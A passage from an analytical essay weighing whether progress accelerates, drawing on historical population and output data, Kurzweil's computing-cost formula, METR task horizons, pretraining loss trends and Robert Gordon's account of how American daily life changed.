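Most of these results rely on *Atlas of World Population History* by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones (1978), who jokingly admitted that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky. Some early figures draw on Roman and Chinese censuses, but estimates for years before about 200 BCE rest only on archaeology and anthropology. In one widely used database, the uncertainty is plus or minus 75 percent for 1 CE and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

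Different datasets usually agree to within about 30 percent, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the agreement comes partly from copying. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces how the datasets borrow from each other. Kremer took most of his figures from McEvedy and Jones, and so did the economic historian Angus Maddison for dates before 1500.

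Errors in such data can go uncorrected for a long time. Hanson's growth modes depend partly on an estimate that half a million people were alive around 750,000 BCE. Roodman checked Kenneth Weiss's original calculation and found that its figures for area and population density multiply to about 9.7 million. Weiss agreed that there was probably an error.

Estimates of output rest on further assumptions. DeLong (1998) inferred ancient incomes from population growth, using a rule that, as Hanson (2000) notes, seems to hold for roughly 1850 to 1950. Any correlation between output growth and population growth in DeLong's series therefore partly reflects that rule. DeLong also multiplied growth since 1800 by a factor of four to account for new and better goods. Roodman left this adjustment out because goods had improved before 1800 too. But Roodman filled gaps in his series by assuming that income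 rose with population, so his ancient figures aren't independent of population either.

Kremer has a partial defense. McEvedy and Jones thought population jumped after major inventions and then leveled off, so any bias in their guesses should work against finding a smooth acceleration. He is also right that errors can't explain the whole increase in growth. At 1 percent a year, the 4 million people of 10,000 BCE would have grown past today's population in less than 800 years, so growth must have been far slower then than in the twentieth century. The data are much weaker evidence of when growth sped up and whether it did so gradually.

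### A smooth curve or a single transition

Ben Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, concludes that the evidence gives little support to hyperbolic growth. He considers the premodern data extremely unreliable and thinks a one-off shift to faster growth around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. Nielsen (2015), in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth*, concludes that output did follow hyperbolas and that there was no takeoff from stagnation.

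Kremer's population figures can be used to test whether all of history follows one hyperbola. A hyperbola drawn through any two of the figures reaches infinity at a particular date, and if the same curve fits all of history, every pair should give about the same date.

| Period | Average growth per year | Year in which a hyperbola through both ends becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004% | about 15,000 CE |
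| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06% | about 560 BCE |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12% | about 420 CE |
| 1–1000 | 0.04% | about 2790 |
| 1000–1500 | 0.09% | about 2330 |
| 1500–1700 | 0.18% | about 2160 |
| 1700–1800 | 0.39% | 2010 |
| 1800–1900 | 0.59% | 2024 |
| 1900–1950 | 0.88% | 2041 |
| 1950–1990 | 1.9% | 2026 |
| 1990–2020 | 1.3% | 2084 |

A hyperbola fits population growth from 1700 to 1990 remarkably well, reaching infinity at dates between 2010 and 2041, but it fits earlier growth badly. Population grew by about 0.07 percent a year both from 5000 BCE to 1 CE and from 1 CE to 1600, although there were 34 times as many people in 1 CE as in 5000 BCE. If the growth rate had risen in proportion to population, the population would have exploded during the Roman Empire.

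On these figures, population grew slowly and unevenly for thousands of years, sped up for about two and a half centuries, and then slowed down. This is closer to Garfinkel's account than to a single hyperbola, although the transition was long and began before steam power could have mattered much. Kremer's own test shows a break in 1800 if the data stop in 1960, but not if they continue to 1990. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Karnofsky still considers accelerating growth a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit. The data are so poor that it is hard to be much more definite.

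The end date also changes with new observations. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that Charlemagne, with the population figures of his time, could have predicted their date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They offered this as support for the formula. It does distinguish their curve from a list of milestones that always ends near its author's own time, since Charlemagne's predicted date would have been many centuries after his. But the claim depends on their choice of population estimates. On Kremer's figures, a hyperbola from 1 CE to 800 becomes infinite around 3500, one from 1 CE to 1600 in 2325, and one from 1 CE to 1800 in 2219.

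Adding more recent data moves the projected date of infinite economic output later. Roodman's median estimate is 2031 with data through 2000 and 2047 with data through 2019. With DeLong's output series, which ends in 2000, the median is 2022. For population alone, Roodman's method gives 2175.

### Why the feedback stopped

World population growth peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. War, famine and disease had interrupted growth before, but this time it slowed because people were having fewer children as they got richer.

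In Kremer's full model, if population takes time to catch up with technology, faster technological growth gradually raises income per person. Once incomes are high enough, people have smaller families and population growth falls. More output then no longer leads to more people, which breaks the feedback loop between population and technology.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to reconcile the acceleration of world growth over 10,000 years with the constant growth rate of output per person in the leading economies over the past 150 years. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that if ideas get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep technology growing at a steady rate. Growth then speeds up only if extra output also makes the population grow faster.

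The explanation fits the timing of the population slowdown well, but the American record less neatly. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. More people going into research, in the United States and elsewhere, may have offset the slowdown. That could keep growth in output per person steady for a long time, but not forever, because the share of people in research can't pass 100 percent.

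The slowdown is also a problem for a broad version of Kurzweil's law, in which better tools are enough to speed up the whole economy. Computers have improved enormously since 1970, but world growth has stayed well below what the earlier acceleration implied.

### Could AI restart it?

AI could restore the feedback between economic output and new ideas. If AI systems can do the work of researchers and other employees, a company can add workers by buying more computers. More output would then pay for more AI workers, which would produce more ideas and more output. This feedback could also run much faster than the old one, because raising a human worker takes about twenty years. Roodman considers AI the most likely route to another economic explosion. Davidson defines explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year and calculates that Roodman's model gives a 50 percent chance of reaching that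 rate by 2043.

Roodman's equations help show how much work AI would have to take over for growth to accelerate. If each 1 percent improvement in technology makes the next step of a given size x percent more expensive, and inputs nobody can increase, such as land, account for a fraction f of production, then growth accelerates when x is less than (1 − f)/f. Roodman works through the case where f is one-tenth, which gives a limit of 9. He estimates from American data for 1930–2015 that x is about 3, well below that limit, so growth would accelerate.

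But that calculation assumes that labor grows with output, and the human labor force no longer does. This makes human labor a fixed input, like land. Wages make up roughly 60 percent of production costs in rich countries, and with f at 0.6 the limit is only about 0.7. An x of 3 is far above that, which is consistent with the lack of acceleration since the 1960s. If AI took over half of that work, f would fall to 0.3 and the limit would rise to 2.3, which is still below 3. With x at 3, growth accelerates only if f falls below one-quarter.

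These figures are rough, and x is especially uncertain, but they make the disagreement more specific. People who expect an explosion think AI will eventually do nearly all the work, including research and building more computers. Skeptics think some essential tasks will remain slow or still need people.

The formula probably understates the skeptics' case, because it assumes that every input keeps the same share of costs however cheap AI becomes. The tasks that AI can't do may instead take up a growing share of time and money. If a tenth of the time needed to develop a drug goes to waiting for patients to respond, even infinitely fast AI can make development at most ten times faster. Regulation, energy supply and the construction of chip factories could impose similar limits.

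An acceleration could still be very large even if such bottlenecks eventually stopped it. World population followed a hyperbola for less than three centuries, but it grew about ninefold between 1700 and 1990.

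## Cost and performance curves of particular technologies

The price of a calculation is much easier to establish than world output in 1 CE, because someone usually recorded what a machine cost and how fast it ran. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. To his surprise, the points curved upward even on a logarithmic scale. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2000.

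That is acceleration in the strict sense, because the percentage growth rate itself rose. Some of Kurzweil's other comparisons in the essay show only ordinary exponential growth. He wrote that the Internet went from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, when few people noticed, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later, when everyone did. It grew fourfold both times. He also wrote that it took ninety years to get the first million instructions per second for $1,000, and that the industry was by then adding that much every day. Anything that doubles every year will be adding one unit a day about nine years after it reaches its first unit.

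### Moore's law and what came before it

Moore's law covers only the latest part of Kurzweil's chart. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. Kurzweil added that smaller transistors ran twice as fast, so computing power quadrupled every two years.

The gain in speed mostly ended around 2005, because faster chips got too hot. Intel's fastest desktop processor ran at 3.8 billion cycles per second in late 2004 and at 6.2 billion twenty years later. Engineers turned to chips that do many calculations at once, such as the graphics processors that now run AI. Kurzweil's theory predicts this kind of replacement, though he expected it to be three-dimensional circuits. Manufacturers now stack memory chips, but most processors are still essentially flat.

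The economist William Nordhaus (2007) compiled a longer history in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He estimated that computing performance had improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people calculated by hand, depending on the measure. He found a major break around World War II, with mechanical calculators improving slowly before it and electronic computers improving very fast after it. If nearly all of the 1.7-trillion-fold gain came between 1945 and 2006, performance doubled about every 18 months.

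Given the break Nordhaus found, Kurzweil's curve may instead show that progress sped up once, when electronics replaced gears and relays, and then continued at a fairly steady rate. Kurzweil's latest book has a chart that starts in 1939 and is roughly straight, which also fits this reading.

The best statistical support for continuing acceleration comes from Béla Nagy and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*. They analyzed six series on the storage, transmission and processing of information, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six they could reject a constant growth rate, but not doubling times that keep shrinking. Other researchers had gathered the data, so Kurzweil's choice of machines can't explain the result. But a series whose growth sped up only once, in the 1940s, would probably also fail a test for constant growth.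 Nagy and colleagues also questioned whether the trends could last.

Doubling times should have kept shrinking since 2000 if the acceleration is continuous, but stayed about the same if there was a single break.

### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil fitted this formula to his twentieth-century machines, where S is calculations per second per $1,000:

log10(S) = 6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

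Kurzweil's formula for the computing power that $1,000 buys gives 10^−5 calculations per second for 1900, or one every 28 hours. It gives about 2.5 billion per second for 2000, about 10^16 for 2023 and about 10^17 for 2026. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950, about 14 months in 2000 and 10.5 months in 2026.

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain in 2023. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* puts that power at 10^16 calculations per second for simulating what each brain region does, and at 10^19 for reproducing every neuron and connection in detail.

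The comparison also depends on what counts as a calculation. In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil's figures from 2000 onward count updates to the connections of a neural network, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than conventional calculations. He estimated that this change of unit alone equaled about six years of progress. The fairest comparison today is therefore with the low-precision arithmetic that AI programs use, where each number uses only a few bits.

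The formula gives 5 × 10^16 for 2025. Nvidia's RTX 5080 graphics card is easy to compare with that figure because it went on sale in January 2025 at a list price of $999.

| Type of calculation | Card's peak, per second | How many times higher the formula is | Year in which the formula reaches the card's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 5.6 × 10^13 | 890 | 2016 |
| 16-bit | 2.3 × 10^14 | 220 | 2018 |
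| 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^14 | 110 | 2019 |
| 4-bit | 9.0 × 10^14 | 56 | 2020 |

These are theoretical peaks, and the price excludes electricity and the rest of the computer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) has similar limits, and it counts only 32-bit calculations, although AI training typically uses faster, less precise ones. Adjusting for inflation helps Kurzweil's case, since $1,000 in 2000 was worth almost $1,900 in 2025, but it closes little of the gap. His own latest chart ends in 2023 at about 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, or 1.3 × 10^14 for $1,000, which is about one-eightieth of what the formula gives.

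The gap has probably not narrowed since. According to Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI trends, the performance per dollar of AI chips has risen 49 percent a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. If the same rate applies to graphics cards, $1,000 in late 2026 buys roughly twice as much computing power as it did when the RTX 5080 came out. The formula's figure has also doubled, so it would still be about 60 times too high even for 4-bit calculations.

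The 2001 forecast missed by five to nine years. Kurzweil argued that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by relatively few years. This is true if doubling times keep shrinking, but at a steady growth rate of 49 percent a year, it takes about ten years to make up a 60-fold shortfall.

The growth rate is stronger evidence against the formula. By the formula, computing power per dollar should be rising 2.2-fold a year in 2026, but Epoch AI puts the rate for AI chips at about 1.5-fold. Genewein and colleagues give the same figure as the average for the past six decades. Epoch AI divides the total performance of the chips sold in a quarter by the dollars spent on them, so its figure can shift when different chips become the best sellers, but a small adjustment for this would not bring it near 2.2.

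The evidence since 2000 therefore favors a single break over continuous acceleration, though it doesn't support the view that computing would level off. Sixty years of growth at roughly 50 percent a year is extraordinary, and Kurzweil correctly predicted that it would outlast the methods used in 2001.

### Airplanes, drugs and corn

Someone who chose airliner speed in 1958 could have drawn an equally impressive chart. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles per hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at well over 500. At that rate of growth, airliners would now fly at more than 12,000 miles per hour. The Boeing 787, introduced in 2011, cruises at about 560. Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, but it burned too much fuel and made too much noise to replace ordinary jets. Airliners did get much safer and more efficient after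 1958, so speed understates their progress since then, and it overstates their progress before.

Drug development became less efficient for decades. Jack Scannell and colleagues (2012), in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency*, found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950, falling about 80-fold after inflation. They named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's name spelled backward. Joseph DiMasi and colleagues estimated in 2016 that each approved drug cost $2.6 billion, including failures and the cost of capital, compared with about $1 billion in their 2003 study, adjusted for inflation. The decline in approvals per dollar seems to have stopped around 2010.

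Corn yields are an example of linear growth. According to the US Department of Agriculture, American farmers harvested about 38 bushels per acre in 1950, 55 in 1960, 153 in 2010 and 171 in 2020. Yields have risen by roughly two bushels a year throughout, so the percentage growth rate has fallen from almost 4 percent a year in the 1950s to little more than 1 percent in the 2010s. Yields had hardly changed for seventy years before hybrid seed began to spread in the 1930s, so here too progress sped up once but did not keep speeding up.

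Kurzweil replies, as he did to Lanier about transportation, that the law covers information technologies. This excludes aircraft and corn fairly easily. Drugs are harder to exclude because finding one involves a great deal of information, yet the cost of an approved drug has not fallen the way the cost of sequencing a genome has.

### How long a task can AI complete?

AI is an information technology by any definition, and some measures of its abilities are clearly accelerating. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks. It defines a model's time horizon as the time people need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,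 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now reaches up to 27 hours.

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold in a year; if it doubles every 3.6 months, it grows tenfold. Its growth rate has therefore risen, while the growth rate of computing power per dollar is no longer rising.

Errors in the human times are unlikely to explain this. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. ErnestScribbler did not test whether METR had recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could bias the results.

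A more serious concern is that METR's tasks may not resemble other work. A program can check most of the answers, and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. Models did much worse when METR asked for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures of AI ability, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check.

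Records from inside AI companies show a lower level. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. So the task length at which they succeed half the time was at most a few hours, far below 27 hours. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

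In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam concludes from such data that the popular forecasts are badly misleading. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle with an 80 percent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. He makes a strong case that the forecasts overstate how long a task agents can handle, but a weaker one that they overstate how fast that length is growing. In October the agents completed 35 percent of four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher share than the 23 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks they had completed in March. At success rates in that range, the length of task they could complete had therefore more than doubled in seven months. Under METR's faster trend, it would have nearly quadrupled.

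### The fall in pretraining loss

OpenAI has also published a measure that doesn't depend on a choice of tasks. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. On the usual scale, a model with a loss of 0.91 gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 40 percent, and a model with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47 percent. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 on the company's own code, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

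In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

The increase is sevenfold partly because the earlier period was so slow. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has caught up. Over the whole record, the fitted loss fell by an average of just under 0.05 a year, so the recent pace is between three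 and four times the long-run average.

OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only a smaller part to automation, though AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its newest models. Mowshowitz mentions two possible flaws in the data, a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens and the small amount of text in the test, but he doubts that the acceleration is an artifact.

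Loss also misses a large part of AI progress. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), points out that pretraining loss doesn't depend on this second stage. According to ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index of AI capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than any of them, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1 and o3.

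AI capability scores rose substantially in those years, even though loss barely improved until 2026, when it began to fall quickly. Part of the apparent acceleration in 2026 therefore reflects a return to pretraining after a period when most progress came from other sources.

### Better technology or more money?

A technology can also improve faster because people spend more on it. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright observed that the labor needed to build an airplane fell by a roughly fixed percentage each time total production doubled. Nagy and colleagues tested this rule on data from 62 technologies in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013). Wright's rule forecast costs slightly better than the assumption that they fall by a fixed percentage each year. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20 percent. If higher demand shortens the doubling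 time from five years to one, costs fall 20 percent every year instead of every five years, even though each doubling has the same effect as before.

Josh You of Epoch AI, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If the chips' performance per dollar rose a steady 1.49-fold a year throughout, spending on them grew about fourfold in 2023 and 1.7-fold a year afterward. Changes in spending would then account for both the rapid growth in 2023 and the slowdown that followed.

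Training compute has grown even faster, about fivefold a year since 2020 by Epoch AI's estimate. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* gives Epoch's breakdown for leading models since 2018: 1.7-fold a year from using more chips, 1.5-fold from longer runs and 1.4-fold from faster chips. Only the last is an improvement in hardware, and it accounts for about a quarter of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale.

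Even for the same chips, the growth rate depends on what is measured. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, because newer chips improve on older ones more in running agents than in raw speed.

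The same problem affects benchmark scores. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found that much of the progress on advanced tests had required more expensive models, but that the price of reaching a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. That fall is better evidence of technical progress than a record score, because spending more can sometimes produce a record without a better method.

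METR studied Anthropic for 11 weeks and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the scores of Anthropic's models on its capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with research. This is evidence for the feedback that Kurzweil describes.

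It is also difficult to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Companies can also increase spending on things other than training compute. At OpenAI, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October at list prices, 62 percent more than in September. A lab that spends that much on research assistance may be buying some of its acceleration. The gain in progress is also much smaller than the gain people feel. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

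### From one technology to all of them

The effect of one technology's progress on the overall rate of progress depends on how much weight that technology has. Suppose that computing accounts for 5 percent of what people spend and improves by 40 percent a year, while everything else improves by 1 percent. The average improvement, weighted by spending, is about 3 percent. If computing's rate of improvement doubles to 80 percent a year, the average rises to about 5 percent. But if computing gets so cheap that its share of spending falls to 1 percent, the average drops to 1.4 percent, even though computing still improves by 40 percent a year. A technology can therefore improve at a constant or rising rate while contributing less and less to overall progress.

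AI's share is growing. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) reports that capital spending by five large technology companies, much of it for AI, equaled 1.33 percent of American GDP in 2025 and 2.3 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Faster progress in AI therefore matters more than it would have a few years ago. But most of this money pays for chips and data centers, and whether AI will raise corn yields or get drugs approved sooner depends on how much of the work in those fields it can do.

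## Comparisons of how past and recent inventions changed daily life

Technologies can also be compared by how much they change the way people live, which charts of prices, speeds and success rates don't show. The American economist Robert Gordon thinks the fastest progress by this measure ended long ago. In his view, nothing since 1970 has changed ordinary life as much as electric light, the car and indoor plumbing did in the century before.

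### American homes from 1870 to 1970

*Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) describes the American home of 1870 as dark, smoky and mostly unheated. People read by candles and oil lamps and took warm bricks to bed. Someone, usually the housewife, carried all the water in and the waste out. According to a survey from the 1880s, the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water, or about 190 pounds a day. In the cities, horses left 5 to 10 tons of manure per square mile every day. Life expectancy was about 45.

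Almost every part of daily life in the United States changed between 1870 and 1970. Inventors produced a practical electric light and a workable internal combustion engine within three months of each other in late 1879. City homes got running water and indoor plumbing between 1890 and 1930. By 1926, 93 percent of Iowa farmers owned a car, whereas in 1870 only the rich had kept a horse and carriage. By 1970, nearly every household appliance except the microwave oven was in general use. The economist Robert Gordon sorted occupations into pleasant and unpleasant ones, by his own judgment, and found that the unpleasant share fell from 87 percent of jobs in 1870 to 22 percent in 2010.

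Gordon's main argument is that many of these improvements could happen only once. Central heating and air conditioning brought rooms to about 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year, and nobody wants them to keep getting warmer. The United States could go from 75 percent rural to 80 percent urban only once. These improvements follow S-curves whose ceilings depend on what people want, so a better method can't raise them as transistors did when they replaced vacuum tubes.

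He finds the same pattern in output per hour of work:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1872–1891 | 0.7% | about 100 years |
| 1891–1972 | 2.3% | 30 years |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4% | 50 years |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3% | 53 years |

Gordon credits the 81 years of fast growth to the inventions of 1870–1900 and their offshoots, and the eight years of fast growth after 1996 to computers and the Internet. If output per hour had kept growing at its 1948–1972 rate, it would have reached $83.20 by 2012. At the slower 1972–1996 rate, it would have reached $49.60. The actual figure was $53.90, so the computer boom closed only about 13 percent of the gap between the two projections.

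The timing doesn't fit Gordon's explanation very well. By his figures, income per person grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1906 and 1929, while electricity, cars and plumbing were transforming the cities. He calls this a puzzle and suspects the measurements are wrong. Growth was much faster after World War II, but the economist Krugman says in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation* (2026) that radical new technologies didn't drive that boom. Productivity is therefore a poor guide to when people's lives changed, which weakens Gordon's figures as evidence but not his description of the homes.

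### Running water or Facebook

Gordon often asked audiences to choose between two options. With the first, they could keep running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, including a laptop with access to Amazon, but nothing invented since. With the second, they could have everything up to Facebook and the iPad, but had to carry their water and use an outhouse. People usually laughed because they found the first option obviously better, though Gordon admitted that he had never asked a group of 15-year-olds.

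Asking people to choose between running water and the last ten years of inventions can't show that invention has slowed down, because running water is a basic necessity and people would keep it in almost any decade. If someone had asked city dwellers in 1912 to give up either running water or everything invented since 1902, most would surely have kept the water, even though that decade produced the airplane and the Model T.

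### The years before World War I

In *Creating the Twentieth Century* (2005), Vaclav Smil argues that 1867 to 1914 was the most inventive period in history. It began with the self-exciting dynamo, which made cheap electricity possible. Power stations, electric motors, gasoline and diesel engines, cheap aluminum, the telephone and radio followed. Near the end of the period, chemists learned to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Smil has estimated that about 40 percent of the world's people depend on fertilizer made this way.

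Smil's case doesn't depend on American kitchens, and it is hard to find anything from the computer age that matches his ammonia example. But he judges inventions partly by how long people have used them, which favors early ones. The diesel engine has been in use for more than a century, and it is too early to know which inventions of the 2020s will last that long.

Robert Atkinson, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argued in 2019 that the pace of change is probably slower now than in some earlier periods. ITIF's *Technology Feels Like It’s Accelerating* reports that Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 and 22 million in 1926. It also reports that electric utilities generated 2 billion kilowatt-hours in 1902 and 69 billion in 1926, which means output doubled about every 4.7 years. By contrast, a new computer that is twice as fast is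 not nearly twice as useful.

Atkinson's figures are good evidence that fast change is not new, but they don't show that change has slowed. Almost any successful technology grows quickly from a tiny base, and one could quote similar figures for smartphones. (Atkinson also lists the sewing machine as new in this period, although it was already common by the 1870s.) He is more persuasive about why people believe in acceleration. Toffler wrote in 1970 that the changes under way were probably bigger than the industrial revolution, and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee made similar claims in 2014. Henry Adams felt much the same in front of an electric generator in 1900.

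### Two journeys of seventy years

People often compare periods by imagining someone moved forward in time. Suppose one American goes from 1870 to 1940 and another from 1940 to 2010. The table uses Gordon's figures where he gives them, and otherwise mostly census figures and official life tables.

| | 1870 | 1940 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Candles, oil lamps, some gas | Electric in about four in five homes | Electric in practically all homes |
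| Water | Carried by hand in most homes | Full plumbing in just over half of homes | Full plumbing in over 99% of homes |
| Fastest passenger travel | Train, about 25 mph | Airliner, about 200 mph | Jet, about 560 mph |
| Crossing the Atlantic | About 8 days | About 4 days by fast liner | About 8 hours |
| Life expectancy at birth | 45 years | 63 years | 79 years |
| Communication | Letters, telegrams | Telephone in over a third of homes, radio in most | Cell phones, email, the Web |
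| Farming's share of jobs | About half | Under a fifth | Under 2% |

Home lighting clearly changed more in the decades before 1940 than between 1940 and 2010. The same was true of water supply only in cities, because almost half of American homes still lacked full plumbing in 1940. For a farm family, the changes between 1940 and 2010 might have included electricity and a flush toilet as well as the Internet.

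Whether travel changed more in the first period or the second depends on the measure. Top speed rose eightfold in the first and less than threefold in the second. But the time it took to cross the Atlantic fell by half in the first and by more than nine-tenths in the second, because hardly anyone flew across an ocean in 1940.

Life expectancy rose by about 18 years in the first period and 16 in the second. Gordon says that it rose three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second half. The official life tables also show a faster rise in the first half, but the ratio is closer to two and a half. The two gains are almost equal here because the 1940s, when antibiotics came into use, are counted in the second period instead of the first.

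In communication, the second traveler probably sees more change. Gordon points out that the telegraph had already made the greatest leap in speed before 1870. Between 1940 and 2010, people became able to reach almost anyone from anywhere and to search much of the world's published knowledge for free.

Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that the mix of American jobs changed more in the 1880s and 1890s than in any decade of the digital era. It changed even more between 1940 and 1970, as farm jobs disappeared and office work grew. The years from 1990 to 2017 were the most stable in nearly 150 years.

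The two travelers saw roughly equal amounts of change, which is a serious problem for Kurzweil's broadest claim. If the rate of progress doubled every ten years, the second traveler should have seen 128 times as much progress as the first, but nothing in the table comes close to that difference.

A comparison starting in 1970 gives even less support to the idea of acceleration, because jets, antibiotics and television all came earlier. Someone moved from an American suburb in 1970 to 2026 could cook dinner, drive to the store and take a shower without much help, but would have to be taught to use a phone. Rob Wiblin told Morris in the 80,000 Hours interview that his life didn't feel so different from his parents' fifty years earlier. But these examples come from rich countries. Hundreds of millions of people in China and India got electric light, piped water and telephones after 1970, so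 their lives changed far more than those of Americans, mostly because of old inventions.

### Fire, language, writing and farming

If running water is a greater invention than the iPad, then fire and language should be greater than running water, since making metal pipes requires fire and organizing a waterworks requires language. One could conclude that the greatest inventions came first and that progress has been slowing ever since.

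This way of ranking inventions guarantees the result. If an invention's importance includes everything that depends on it, then fire gets credit for the steam engine, the power station and the computer, while the computer gets credit only for what came after it. As long as later inventions do more good than harm, the older one always ranks higher, and it would do so even if progress were speeding up enormously.

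Asking what people would lose without each invention also fails to divide the credit between them. If a railway is worth 100 and needs both an engine and rails, removing either one loses the full 100, so the two together seem to be worth 200. One could give each of them 50, but the railway also needs coal mining, iron smelting, writing and fire. Each invention's share then depends on how many others one lists, a problem that also affects lists of milestones.

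One could instead count only what an invention changed when it arrived. Fire was perhaps the largest improvement of all, bringing warmth, cooked food and protection from predators. But people seem to have taken many thousands of years to master it, and at almost any point in that time, someone moved seventy years into the future would have noticed nothing new. Farming also took thousands of years to develop. Writing is about 5,000 years old, but most of the world's people couldn't read until the twentieth century.

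An early invention can matter more than a recent one even though life changed far more slowly when it appeared. Gordon accepts that growth accelerated in the past but denies that the acceleration continued. By his figures, income per person in the leading country tripled in the five centuries to 1800, almost doubled over about the next century, and then doubled in the 28 years after 1929.

### What output statistics miss

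Gordon's critics reply that his productivity figures leave out much of what computers do for people. Economists measure output largely by the market price of goods and services, but a web search or an online map is usually free. When Wikipedia replaced printed encyclopedias, measured output could fall even though readers had more to read.

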